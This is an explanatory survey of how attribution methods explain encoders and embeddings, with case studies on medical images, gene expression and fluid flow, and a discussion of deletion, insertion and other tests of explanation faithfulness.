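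One prompt described a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue. In the image, turning down one latent removed the tents and umbrellas that its heatmap covered, and turning down another removed strings of lights. With an empty prompt, latents from a block that mostly affects composition often produced related objects, while those from a style block produced textures. The effect of a latent did not always match its heatmap. In a block that adds local details, three of the nine most active latents did not have the expected effect, and most changes to latents in the U-Net's middle block were barely visible.

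In a larger test, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of images from prompts that differed in one respect, such as a pig and a bunny with big eyes. They outlined the relevant objects with a segmentation model, then moved the latents most active inside one outline into the generation of the other image. In eight of nine kinds of edit, this brought the image closer to the new prompt than moving individual neurons did, for the same amount of change to the original. The exception was deleting objects, where the object sometimes moved elsewhere. Moving all of the block's activations inside the outline, without an SAE, was also highly effective. The main benefit of the SAE was finer control over what to move.

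These experiments show where a latent is active and how it changes the picture, but they don't trace its activity back to the prompt. The U-Net's blocks contain attention between locations, so, as in CLIP, the cause of a latent's activity may lie outside the area its heatmap highlights. One could apply the idea behind CaFE here by attributing a latent's activation at one location to the prompt's word vectors and the initial noise. With one denoising step, this takes a single backward pass from the latent's block to these inputs. With more steps, the noisy image that enters each later step already depends on the prompt, so the attribution would also have to go back through the earlier steps.

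## Uses on medical images, gene expression and fluid flow

Nobody knows in advance which pixels of an X-ray an encoder will depend on, so applied studies compare their attributions with what people already know about the data. A lung infection, for example, shows in the lungs and not in the text around them. Similar knowledge exists about genes and about moving air or water. Some of these comparisons are much easier to pass than others.

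### Splitting a similarity into pairs of features

Label-free importance shows which features of one input keep its representation similar to a reference. BiLRP, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) by Eberle and colleagues, also shows which features of the other input they match. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, use it to ask why an encoder f places two images x and x′ close together. The explanation target is the dot product f(x) · f(x′). BiLRP runs LRP for every latent variable on both images and combines the results:

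Bᵢⱼ = Σₖ (relevance of feature i in x for latent k) × (relevance of feature j in x′ for latent k).

The toy encoder from earlier has the latent variables h₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = relu(x₂ + x₃). The inputs (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) both have the representation (1, 1), so their similarity is 2. The basic LRP rule gives these relevances:

| Latent variable | Input (2, 1, 0) | Input (1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
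| h₁ | (2, −1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| h₂ | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

Three pairs of features have non-zero scores: 2 for x₁ and x′₁, −1 for x₂ and x′₁, and 1 for x₂ and x′₃. These scores add up to the similarity of 2. Summing them over the features of the second input gives (2, 0, 0), the label-free map of the first input from earlier. The pair scores show the two contributions of x₂ that cancel in this map.

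Two images of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels, so Kauffmann and colleagues add up the scores within patches and draw lines between the patches that contribute most. *Making ML models more transparent*, a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where BiLRP's developers work, reports that the image classifier VGG-16 correctly represented rotated copies of an image as similar, but did so because of a small circle in the centre that looked the same after rotation.

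### Text on chest X-rays

PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and captions. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on its representations to detect COVID-19. They combined two collections of scans to imitate the start of the pandemic, when positive scans were scarce. One had 2,597 scans without COVID-19 that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collected between 1992 and 2015. The other, from GitHub, had 342 positive and 193 negative scans from many sources.

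The classifier's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative scans, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH scan correctly, but its balanced accuracy on the GitHub scans was 75.2%, and it labelled 10 of the 25 negative GitHub scans in the test set (40%) as COVID-19. With so few scans, the true error rate on negative GitHub scans could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 59%, and even 23% would be a problem for a diagnostic tool.

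For pairs of COVID-positive scans, BiLRP traced the similarity to text printed on both images. Kauffmann and colleagues call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner for clues. Medical knowledge lets us judge the text irrelevant, since it is not a symptom of COVID.

LRP maps of the classifier suggest how the text led to false positives. Most of the negative training scans came from the NIH and typically had annotations in the upper right corner, which the classifier treated as evidence against COVID-19. The negative GitHub scans had different annotations and so lacked this evidence. Comparing accuracy between the two sources could also reveal the weakness, but only if one knew where each scan came from. BiLRP doesn't need that information, although someone has to look at the maps and recognise that the text is irrelevant.

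### Adding a logo to every truck

BiLRP showed that CLIP's similarity score for two photographs of garbage trucks depended partly on a text logo in the lower left corner of both. A map that highlights text does not prove that the text changes any predictions, so Kauffmann and colleagues tested this by inserting a similar logo into all 400 ImageNet test photographs of eight kinds of truck.

The accuracy of a linear classifier on CLIP's representations fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, a difference of 18 mistakes. Calling another vehicle a garbage truck now accounted for 55.1% of its mistakes, compared with less than 15% for each of the other models. Those were SimCLR, Barlow Twins (which also learns by comparing altered versions of the same image) and an ordinary classifier, and none lost more than 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. These figures are from tables in the preprint, but the text of its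 supplement gives CLIP's original accuracy as 86.6%.

The repair also supports the explanation. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the channels in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. With five channels removed, accuracy was 85.2% on the original photographs and 85.0% with logos. Removing 20 lowered both to 81.2%, so the method works only if few enough channels are removed.

The results for fish are less clear. For CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, the maps highlighted the people holding the fish. On photographs with people, after balancing the kinds of fish, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. But SimCLR scored only 78.4% on photographs without people, so the presence of a person doesn't explain its lower accuracy. Only Barlow Twins did clearly worse with people than without (75.6% against 81.1%).

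None of these models generates images, so VAEs and diffusion models don't necessarily have the same fault. However, BIFOLD notes that CLIP can be a starting point for generative tasks such as writing text about images, and a system built this way might inherit CLIP's reliance on text.

### A fault that pixels did not show

The choice of input features can also hide a problem. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which scores a photograph by its distance to the most similar photographs of intact products. Maps of each pixel's contribution to the score highlighted mostly the real defects and some of the background.

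To find out what the detector used in the background, they added two steps in front of it that cancel each other out. The first converts the image into frequencies, from broad shapes to fine detail, and the second converts it back. The score stays the same, but LRP can now divide it among frequencies as well as pixels. Much of the unexplained part came from high frequencies, which are very fine detail unrelated to defects.

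This explanation implies that shrinking the photographs more smoothly should harm the detector, even though it improves the images. When Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a smoother method, the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. When they blurred the images before passing them to the detector, the switch barely changed the score (0.94 before and 0.93 after). Because the attribution correctly predicted the effect of a new change, it is more convincing than one that only looks sensible.

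### Tissue layers in a mouse's olfactory bulb

Brocki and Chung applied their concept saliency maps to a slice of a mouse's olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that receives signals about smell. The data give the activity of 16,573 genes at 267 spots on the slice. Each gene is one sample, and its activity at the 267 spots forms a picture on a 32 by 32 grid. A VAE reduces each picture to 20 latent variables. The input features are places in the tissue, so a saliency map shows where a gene's activity affects the concept score, not which genes the concept depends on.

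The concepts were three layers of tissue, each with a marker gene that earlier work had found to be especially active there: *Penk* in the granular cell layer, *Doc2g* in the glomerular layer and *Kctd12* in the outer layer. For each marker, Brocki and Chung took the 50 genes whose latent representations correlated most with the marker's, and averaged those representations to get the concept vector. They then made maps for other genes and compared them by eye with the known layers. The map of *Itm2b* for the *Penk* concept highlighted the inner part of the slice, where the granular cell layer is, while the outer layers almost vanished.

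The match is weak evidence, because the markers' locations define the concepts. If the encoder were linear, with z = Wx, and x̄ were the average picture of the 50 genes, the concept vector would be Wx̄ and the gradient of the concept score would be

WᵀWx̄.

If the encoder were PCA, and ignoring the centring of the data, encoding x̄ and decoding it again would give this picture. It would show the granular cell layer for every gene, including genes that are inactive there. The real encoder isn't linear, so its maps can differ between genes, but one would expect a map to resemble the right layer anyway.

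A harder test would be to define the concept without using location, for example by choosing genes with a common function, and then check whether the maps highlight the tissue where that function takes place. Brocki and Chung suggest using functional annotations as a next step.

### Ranking pathways and tracing them to genes

In most work on gene expression, a sample is a cell or a piece of tissue and the input features are its genes. *PAUSE* (Janizek, Spiro and colleagues, 2023) mainly uses a VAE whose latent variables are named from the start after pathways, which are groups of genes that databases list as taking part in the same process. Each pathway has a separate module that receives only that pathway's genes.

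With a few hundred pathways, one has to decide which to look at. PAUSE ranks them by how much they help the generator G reconstruct the data. Its explanation target is the reconstruction error for a sample x,

ℓ(z) = ‖x − G(z)‖²,

which it attributes to the latent variables by Integrated Gradients, from a baseline such as all zeros to the sample's own z. Averaging over all samples gives each pathway's importance. For example, suppose x = (3, 1), the generator simply outputs z, and z = (3, 1). The error falls from 10 at the baseline to 0, and the attributions are −9 and −1. Each pathway's score is the amount of squared error it removes, much like the variance that a principal component explains.

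These attributions can differ in sign when two pathways contribute to the same gene, although Janizek and colleagues expect them all to have the same sign because more information should never increase the error. For example, if the gene's value is 1 and the generator outputs z₁ + z₂ with z = (2, −1), the attributions are −2 and +1. They add up to the total change in error, −1, but the second pathway seems harmful when it is only correcting the first. Such pathways could receive misleading ranks.

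After this ranking, PAUSE applies Integrated Gradients again, this time to the encoder, to find which genes determine an important latent variable. Each gene's score is its average absolute attribution over the samples.

Janizek and colleagues checked the ranking on blood cells, about half of which had been exposed to interferon-β, a protein that triggers antiviral defences. PAUSE did not use labels showing which cells had been exposed, but it ranked interferon signalling and two related pathways in its top ten, as did a ranking that used the labels. However, in intestinal cells from mice with a parasite infection, the ranking with labels included a pathway for presenting antigens that PAUSE ranked low. A pathway can differ reliably between two groups of cells and still account for little of the overall variation.

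In a stricter check of the genes, Janizek and colleagues removed the interferon pathways from the model and added a module with access to all genes. The 50 most important genes for each of the module's latent variables included significantly more interferon-related genes than expected by chance. When they instead removed a pathway that should be irrelevant to interferon, the top genes matched no pathway. The attributions thus recovered a process that was present in the data but missing from the model's named pathways.

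Another example, a model of T cells (a type of immune cell), shows why the signs matter. Four of its latent variables belonged to the same signalling pathway and had the same two top genes, *PTPRC* and *PTPN22*. One rose with *PTPRC* and fell with *PTPN22*, while another fell with both. Of these two, only the second distinguished activated cells from resting ones. A ranking by absolute values would have made them look alike.

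The modules guarantee that a latent variable uses only its pathway's genes. *A variational autoencoder trained with priors from canonical pathways increases the interpretability* (Liu, Rosenhahn and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser constraint. It gives each of 50 latent variables a prior centred on the average activity of one pathway's genes in the sample, but the encoder can use any gene. Increasing the weight of the prior to 250 brought the latent variables closer to their pathways and roughly doubled the reconstruction error. In such a model, a latent variable named after a pathway may not depend on that pathway's genes, and attributing the variable to genes would show whether it does.

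### From brain samples to worms

Janizek and colleagues then applied PAUSE to post-mortem brain samples, collected by several studies, from people with and without Alzheimer's disease. At first, the latent space mainly separated the samples by study. The team therefore gave the VAE each sample's study as an extra input and penalised dependence between the latent variables and the study. Without this step, the pathways ranked as most important might have reflected differences between laboratories.

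The top-ranked pathway was oxidative phosphorylation, the process by which mitochondria produce most of a cell's energy. Four of the 20 most important genes for the pathway's leading latent variable encode parts of Complex I, a group of proteins that starts this process. This does not necessarily single out Complex I, because the module could use only genes from this pathway, and many of them encode parts of Complex I. Four out of 20 would be notable only if Complex I genes made up much less than a fifth of the pathway.

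As an independent check, the team used worms that produce human amyloid-β, the protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The protein builds up in the worms' muscles and paralyses them as they age. Reducing the activity of any of 13 worm genes that correspond to human Complex I genes delayed the paralysis. About half of these genes had a stronger effect than *daf-2*, one of the best-known genes for suppressing amyloid-β toxicity in worms.

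This is unusually strong support for a hypothesis that came from a latent variable, but it does not test the attributions. The comparison groups were worms with no gene suppressed and worms with *daf-2* suppressed. To test the ranking, researchers would also have to suppress genes that PAUSE scored as unimportant and check whether the effect is smaller. The mechanism is also unclear, since Complex I may contribute to the damage or suppressing it may trigger a protective response. Janizek and colleagues leave that question to future experiments.

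### Vortices behind an obstacle

In fluid dynamics, the known structures are vortices. In *X-CAL*, Sanchis-Agudo, Cremades and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated flow around a square column standing on a flat surface. They trained a β-VAE on 25,000 snapshots of a vertical slice through the flow. Each snapshot gives two velocity components at every point on a 288 by 96 grid, and the encoder compresses these 55,296 numbers to three. The reconstructions retained about 94% of the energy in the fluctuations.

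To find which parts of the flow determine each latent variable, they used expected gradients with 7,000 snapshots as baselines. They then kept only the points with high attributions, which form separate patches that can be compared with vortices. They chose the cut-off that produced the most patches, so the outlines partly reflect that choice.

Sanchis-Agudo and colleagues computed the generator's maps by decoding each latent variable on its own, with the others set to zero, and averaging the energy of the result. The generator's map for the third latent variable matched the vortex that forms at the top of the column. The encoder's map for this variable is harder to interpret, because they place it low in the wake in one passage and from the top to the middle in another. The comparison with known vortices is therefore loose, and the clearest match is in the generator's map.

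They also tried the method on the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic solutions. They used the three changing values as the strengths of three fixed spatial patterns and trained VAEs on the combined pictures. The generator's maps resembled mixtures of the original patterns, but the encoder's attributions had a butterfly shape. This isn't necessarily an error, because expected gradients multiply each derivative by the picture's difference from the baseline. Even if an encoder's derivative had exactly the shape of one pattern, the attribution would have the shape of that pattern multiplied by the difference. So a correct attribution map need not match the pattern that generated the data, even when that pattern is known.

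*X-CAL* also examines how the latent variables affect each other over time by measuring how much one variable's past reduces the uncertainty about another's future. It separates information that only one variable provides from information that several share or that appears only in combination. For instance, the third latent variable's past gave information about the first one's future that no other variable did. Sanchis-Agudo and colleagues call this causality, but they inferred it from observation without changing any latent variable. They acknowledge that the results for the latent variables of the Lorenz system cannot substitute for those of the original variables. In a simulated flow, one could run a direct test by weakening the vortex that a map highlights, rerunning the simulation and seeing what changes.

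### Embeddings that have no encoder

Many scientists look at their data through t-SNE, a method that arranges samples on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together. It adjusts the positions of all the points at once and does not learn a function from inputs to positions, so there is nothing to differentiate in the usual way. Jung, He and colleagues (2026), in *MEDALLION*, supply the missing encoder by training a neural network f̂ to reproduce the finished map. For samples xᵢ at positions zᵢ, it minimises the average of

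‖f̂(xᵢ) − zᵢ‖².

They then apply Integrated Gradients to each of the two coordinates and add up the absolute values for each input feature. Differentiating t-SNE directly, with their own version of an existing method, took 14 hours and gave values near zero everywhere.

The sum of absolute values is flawed because it changes when the map is rotated, even though rotation doesn't affect the t-SNE objective, which depends only on distances between points. For example, a feature with attributions of 1 and 0 for the two coordinates has a score of 1. After a 45-degree rotation, both attributions are about 0.71 in size and the score is 1.41. The square root of the sum of squares would be 1 in both cases.

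On small pictures of handwritten digits, Jung and colleagues compared the attributions with the pixels that mattered to two classifiers trained on the labels. One comparison method, BIR, fits a simple model around each sample, and LIMEADE does something similar. MEDAL trains the encoder together with a generator that reconstructs the pictures. The table shows average correlations:

| Attributions for the t-SNE map | With a neural network classifier | With a random forest |
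|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | 0.377 | 0.355 |
| MEDAL | 0.342 | 0.291 |
| BIR | −0.010 | 0.114 |
| LIMEADE | −0.016 | 0.040 |

The new encoders did much better than the other methods, but a correlation of 0.38 is still modest. It is unclear how high the correlation should be, since t-SNE was not given the labels and may separate the digits by other pixels. The neural network's attributions also came from Integrated Gradients, which could have raised the agreement. However, the methods ranked in the same order for the random forest, whose attributions did not come from Integrated Gradients.

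The gene expression test checked whether the top genes for a type of cell included its known markers. In immune cells from tumours, the top ten for B cells included the markers *CD79B* and *MS4A1*. The markers *NKG7* and *GNLY* also appeared for natural killer cells, even though these cells had no clear region of their own on the map. This test is fairly easy to pass, because a marker is by definition unusually active in its type of cell. It therefore usually lies far from the baseline, which tends to raise its Integrated Gradients score.

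In a dataset of 23,800 mouse brain cells, the top ten genes for astrocytes, a type of supporting cell, included no consistent markers, and MEDAL's generator reconstructed these cells poorly. Jung and colleagues treat high reconstruction error as a warning that the map has distorted a group of cells, and they advise caution about labelling such cells from the attributions.

The attributions describe the new encoder, not the t-SNE method that made the map, just as with an encoder trained for a GAN. If two genes always rise and fall together, the encoder can place every cell correctly using either one or both, although t-SNE used both to compute the distances. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this and note that nobody has correct attributions for t-SNE to compare with.

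## Testing an explanation by removing or inserting input features

Known tissue layers and marker genes can confirm a map only when somebody already knows roughly what it should show. Another kind of test, which needs no such knowledge, is to change the input features that the attribution ranks highest and check whether the latent quantity responds. If certain pixels raise a face's smile score, removing them should lower the score quickly, and adding them to a blurred copy of the photograph should restore it quickly.

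### The test step by step

For a concept score S = v · f(x), where f is the encoder, the deletion test has these steps:

1. Attribute the score to the pixels and rank them from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Choose a baseline image, such as a black image or a blurred copy of the photograph.
3. Replace the top-ranked pixels with the baseline's, perhaps 1% at a time, and compute S after each replacement.
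4. Plot S against the share of pixels replaced and calculate the area under the curve.
5. Repeat with the pixels in random order.

A good ranking gives a smaller area than a random one does. The insertion test starts from the baseline and adds the photograph's pixels in the same ranked order, so a good ranking gives a larger area.

The toy encoder from earlier has the latent variables h₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = relu(x₂ + x₃), and the concept vector is (1, −0.5). At the input (2, 1, 0), Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zeros gives (2, −1.5, 0), so the order is x₁, x₃, x₂. The score changes as follows:

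- deletion: 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0
- insertion: 0, 2, 2, 0.5

With the horizontal axis scaled from 0 to 1, the areas are −0.25 for deletion and 1.42 for insertion. The average area over all six orders is 0.47 in both tests. The two averages must be equal because a random order leaves a random set of features visible in either test. If random orders give clearly different areas for the two tests, the cause is probably a mistake in the code or too few random orders.

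Without a named concept, one can measure how far the whole representation moves. Crabbé and van der Schaar call this the latent shift:

‖f(x) − f(x with the M most important features replaced)‖.

Label-free importance explains the dot product of the two representations, not the latent shift. In the toy encoder, label-free Integrated Gradients gives (2, 0, 0), which ranks x₁ first. But setting x₁ to zero moves the representation from (1, 1) to (0, 1), a shift of 1, while setting x₂ to zero moves it to (2, 0), a shift of 1.41. So an attribution can be correct for the dot product and still miss the feature whose removal causes the largest latent shift.

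### Latent shift on three encoders

Crabbé and van der Schaar ran this check on an autoencoder that removes noise from MNIST digits, an autoencoder that reconstructs ECG5000 heartbeat recordings, and a SimCLR encoder for CIFAR-10 photographs. For the heartbeats, the features were points in time instead of pixels. They averaged the latent shift over each test set for several values of M.

The shift rose steeply as they replaced the few most important features, then more slowly. With every attribution method they tried, the shift was significantly larger than when they replaced random features. Label-free Integrated Gradients produced the largest shifts on all three encoders.

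A random order is easy to beat, though, at least for the digits. Roughly four fifths of the pixels in an MNIST image are black, so with a black baseline, most random replacements would change nothing, and any method that found the pen strokes would do better. Integrated Gradients finds them automatically, because it gives zero to every pixel that equals the baseline. Ranking pixels by brightness alone would be a more demanding comparison.

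### The result depends on the question

Lin and colleagues used insertion and deletion to compare explanation targets. They tested COCOA, which explains why an input resembles a corpus more than a foil, against label-free similarity and a version of COCOA without the foil. Their encoders were SimCLR for ImageNet, the related model SimSiam for CIFAR-10, and a network trained to recognise abnormal bone X-rays from the MURA collection. They drew 250 held-out images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and 50 from MURA. The baseline was a blurred copy of each image.

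Their main measure was the probability that a classifier assigned to the corpus class. The table shows insertion scores for maps made with the random masks of RISE, which turn label-free similarity into RELAX:

| Explanation target | ImageNet, image of the corpus class | CIFAR-10, image of the corpus class | CIFAR-10, image of another class | MURA, image of the other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
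| RELAX | 0.396 | 0.630 | 0.039 | 0.330 |
| Corpus without foil | 0.394 | 0.588 | 0.086 | 0.497 |
| COCOA | 0.456 | 0.663 | 0.107 | 0.590 |
| Random order | 0.269 | 0.329 | 0.070 | 0.406 |

RELAX did much better than random order when the image belonged to the corpus class, but worse than random when it came from another class. This makes sense because the pixels that keep a dog photograph similar to itself are often the ones that make it look like a dog. If the corpus consists of cats, inserting those pixels early lowers the probability of "cat".

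In these cases, the test measured something different from what RELAX explained, and RELAX was not wrong about the encoder. A score below random can therefore mean that the test doesn't match the explanation target, and one should rule out this mismatch before blaming the attribution method.

COCOA did better in nearly all comparisons. One exception was with Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 images of the corpus class, where COCOA scored 0.386 and label-free similarity scored 0.403. For ImageNet images of another class, all the probabilities were below 0.002, so COCOA's lead there means little in practice.

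### When the metric is the target

Lin and colleagues also ran the tests with COCOA's own explanation target as the measure, using the same corpus and foil. COCOA scored best every time, which they call "perhaps unsurprising" because the metric and the target were the same function. They added the classifier for this reason. For SimCLR and SimSiam, they trained a linear classifier on the encoder's representations, and for the X-rays they used the network's final layer.

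The classifier makes the test less circular, but it isn't independent. It takes the same representation as input, and the direction it uses to recognise the corpus class is probably similar to COCOA's difference of means. A target with a different direction would be at a disadvantage even if it described the encoder accurately.

Circularity is a problem when comparing different targets, because using one of them as the metric decides the result in advance. But someone who has already settled on a smile score as the target and wants to choose between Integrated Gradients and RISE should use that score as the metric, since both methods are supposed to explain it.

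### Masked inputs are unlike the training data

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) argues that deletion tests are unreliable because they produce unrealistic inputs. For example, a face with a blurred mouth or thousands of scattered black pixels resembles nothing in CelebA. A highly non-linear model can behave unpredictably on such inputs, so the change in its output may have little to do with the missing feature. The paper also points out that nobody knows which baseline value removes a feature completely without affecting others. A black patch over the mouth hides the teeth, but the encoder might respond to it as if it were a beard.

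One response is to retrain the model. ROAR (remove and retrain), by Hooker and colleagues, replaces the pixels that an explanation ranks highest in every training and test image, trains a new classifier on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy it loses. Because the new classifier was trained on such images, a loss of accuracy is more likely to reflect missing information. But the test measures how the new classifier behaves, not the original. If two pixels carry the same information and the original model used only one, the new model can use the other, which makes the pixel the original used look unimportant.

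Accuracy can't be measured without labels, and retraining the VAE on altered images would produce a new latent space in which the old concept vector has no meaning. One could instead keep the original concept scores and train a new network to predict them from the altered images. The drop in the variance it explains would show how much information about the scores the removed pixels contained.

In the example of the mouth and forehead, the mouth's brightness is smile plus lighting, the forehead's is lighting alone, and the encoder subtracts one from the other to get the smile. If smile and lighting vary independently and by equal amounts, a linear model that sees only the mouth can explain half of the variance in the smile score, and one that sees only the forehead can explain none. Removing the mouth therefore loses all of the information about the smile, and removing the forehead loses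 half, even though the forehead is useless by itself. A full test takes a lot of compute because it requires training a new network for every attribution method and every share of removed pixels.

### Removal along the data manifold

Another reply is to remove something while keeping the image realistic. *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions* (2024) does this with a VAE, for properties such as the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. Let p(x) be a differentiable formula for the property and G the VAE's generator. The method encodes an image as z and moves z in small steps along

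J_G(z)ᵀ ∇p(G(z)),

where J_G(z) is the matrix of the generator's derivatives. By the chain rule, this is the latent direction in which the property changes fastest. The steps go up or down as needed and stop when the property reaches its average over the dataset. After every image has gone through this, the property no longer varies, and one can measure how much accuracy a classifier loses.

The experiments used drawings of ellipses whose two classes differed only in aspect ratio, brain scans of 925 people with and without Alzheimer's, and cell nuclei of six types. As a control, the method also removed random linear functions of the pixels:

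| Property removed | Ellipses | Hippocampus | Cell nuclei |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, images reconstructed by the VAE | 85.4% | 81.6% | 58.1% |
| Random linear functions | 78.6% | 81.6% | 52.4% |
| Aspect ratio | 49.4% | 79.8% | 51.9% |
| Size or volume | 81.2% | 53.0% | 44.9% |
| Guessing | about 50% | 50% | 16.7% |

Removing aspect ratio, the feature that distinguishes the classes, lowered the ellipse classifier's accuracy to chance, and removing volume lowered the Alzheimer's classifier's accuracy nearly to chance. The method is less precise about small effects. Removing random functions lowered the ellipse classifier's accuracy by almost 7 percentage points, and removing vertical position lowered it slightly more, to 75.0%, although position had nothing to do with the classes. So a drop in accuracy is good evidence that a classifier depends on a feature only if it is much larger than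 the drop from removing random functions.

For the face VAE, p could be the brightness of the mouth region, and the smile score could replace accuracy. The test would need a separately trained generator, because the face VAE's own generator and encoder were trained to fit each other. It also applies to properties that a person has defined, not to a ranking of individual pixels. And because the images stay realistic, changing the mouth may also change the cheeks, and the test then attributes both effects to the mouth.

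### Baselines that the test and the method share

The toy encoder shows that a deletion test can favor the explanation that shares its baseline. Integrated Gradients gives x₃ an attribution of 0 with the baseline (0, 0, 0) and 0.5 with the baseline (0, 0, 1). Replacing x₃ with 0 leaves the score unchanged, matching the attribution of 0. Replacing it with 1 lowers the score from 0.5 to 0, matching the attribution of 0.5.

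Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) make this argument in general form in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. Suppose a metric perturbs the input at random, uses the attributions to predict the model's response with a linear formula, and averages the squared errors. The attributions that score best are then a linear fit to the model's responses at those perturbed inputs. With Gaussian noise, this fit is essentially what the attribution method LIME computes. If the noise becomes very small, the best attributions are the gradient. If the perturbations replace feature values with the dataset's averages in suitable proportions, they are the SHAP values. Rawal, Fu and colleagues conclude that such a metric may just reflect a preference for one method.

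The practical remedy is to run the test with several baselines, including at least one that none of the competing methods used, and check whether the methods keep the same ranking. Published tests use different baselines. COCOA's insertion test started from a blurred image, while the insertion test for CaFE's explanations of SAE latents started from a blank one, so their areas under the curve are not comparable.

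### Testing without artificial inputs

Rawal and colleagues reject perturbation altogether. They also reject the main alternative, comparing an explanation with a supposedly correct one. For linear models, some benchmarks treat the model's coefficients as the correct explanation for every input. Many of these benchmarks' metrics compare only the order or the signs of the importances. An explanation then gets the same score whether the model's coefficients are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98, although the second feature hardly matters when its coefficient is 0.01 and matters almost as much as the first when it is 0.98.

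Their own test, AXE, measures whether the features that an explanation picks out can predict the model's output:

1. For each input, take the n features with the largest attributions.
2. Find the k inputs in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the input from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Report how often the prediction is right over the whole dataset.

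Suppose a model's output depends only on whether x₁ is positive, and the data form four clusters around (±2, ±2). For the point (2, 2), if an explanation picks x₁, the neighbours found using that feature all have the same output and predict the point's output correctly, whereas if it picks x₂, the neighbours have both outputs and the prediction is no better than chance. A perturbation test can distinguish the two explanations only when its changes to x₁ are large enough to cross zero, and many of those changes create points outside the clusters.

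Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models built to mislead LIME and SHAP. These models used a protected attribute, such as sex or race, to make decisions about credit or crime, but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. As a result, both methods attributed the decisions to a harmless decoy feature. A good test should prefer an explanation that names the protected attribute. AXE did so in all 10 cases, while a metric that perturbs the important features failed in 3 and one that perturbs the unimportant features failed in 7.

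This is strong evidence against relying on perturbation when someone may have tampered with the model. However, a feature can predict an output without causing it. If the cheeks rise with every smile, AXE, like the covariance pattern, would favour them over the forehead, even if the encoder uses only the forehead.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE only on tabular data. One could apply it to a latent concept by predicting an input's concept score from the average score of its neighbours. That seems feasible for gene expression, where each feature has a fixed meaning, but less so for photographs, since faces that match on a few pixels may have little else in common.

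### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) splits faithfulness into two conditions. Agreement means the attributions predict the effects of interventions, such as hiding a word, to within a stated tolerance. Validity means the model's training covered inputs like the altered ones. An ordinary deletion test checks agreement but does not ensure validity. AXE avoids the validity problem by using only real inputs, but it makes no interventions, so it cannot establish agreement.

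Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs try to make attributions valid by how they train the model. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns to fill in words hidden behind a mask token, so the token comes to represent missing information. A word's attribution is then the change in the output's score when the mask token replaces that word. They argue that no method applied after training can guarantee valid attributions for ordinary models.

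Masking during training helps, but it doesn't guarantee that either condition holds. Training hides words at random, so the model may rarely have seen inputs with all the most important words hidden, as they are in a deletion test. Attributions can also fail to match the effect of removing several features together. If the output is x₁x₂ and both inputs are 1, replacing either one with 0 lowers the output by 1, so each gets an attribution of 1. The attributions add up to 2, but replacing both inputs lowers the output by only 1.

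The same idea could work for image encoders. Crabbé and van der Schaar, for example, trained one autoencoder to fill in missing pixels, so its training images included incomplete ones. A deletion test that hides pixels in the same way should be more trustworthy for such a model than for an ordinary VAE.

### Why criteria rank explanations differently

Even insertion and deletion can disagree. For COCOA on CIFAR-10 images of the corpus class, Lin and colleagues report these scores:

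| Attribution method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.386 | 0.230 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.508 | 0.211 |
| RISE | 0.663 | 0.256 |

RISE scores best of the three methods on insertion and worst on deletion, and the gaps are much larger than the uncertainty over five runs. RISE makes smooth maps, so inserting its top pixels probably reveals whole recognisable patches. Gradient-based maps are more scattered, and removing scattered pixels may disrupt the image sooner.

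Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such conflicts are not measurement errors. They rewrite eight published criteria in a common form that specifies which altered inputs to compare, what counts as a favourable response, and how to combine the results. The criteria fall into three groups. Some check whether the attribution values predict how much the score changes. Others, including deletion tests, check whether disturbing the chosen features lowers the score. The rest, including insertion tests, check whether the chosen features are enough to keep the score high or whether disturbing the other features leaves it unchanged.

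They prove that criteria from different groups can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A small example shows how. Suppose a smile score is

S = 2 × max(teeth, mouth corners) + cheeks,

where each feature is 1 if visible and 0 if hidden. With everything visible, S is 3. One explanation names the teeth and another names the cheeks. Showing only the teeth gives a score of 2 and showing only the cheeks gives 1, so the teeth win. But hiding the teeth changes nothing, because the corners of the mouth still count, while hiding the cheeks lowers the score to 2. By that criterion the cheeks win. Both results are correct.

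Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the criterion for choosing an explanation should match what the explanation is supposed to show. Their case study is the notice in which a US lender must give a rejected applicant the main reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

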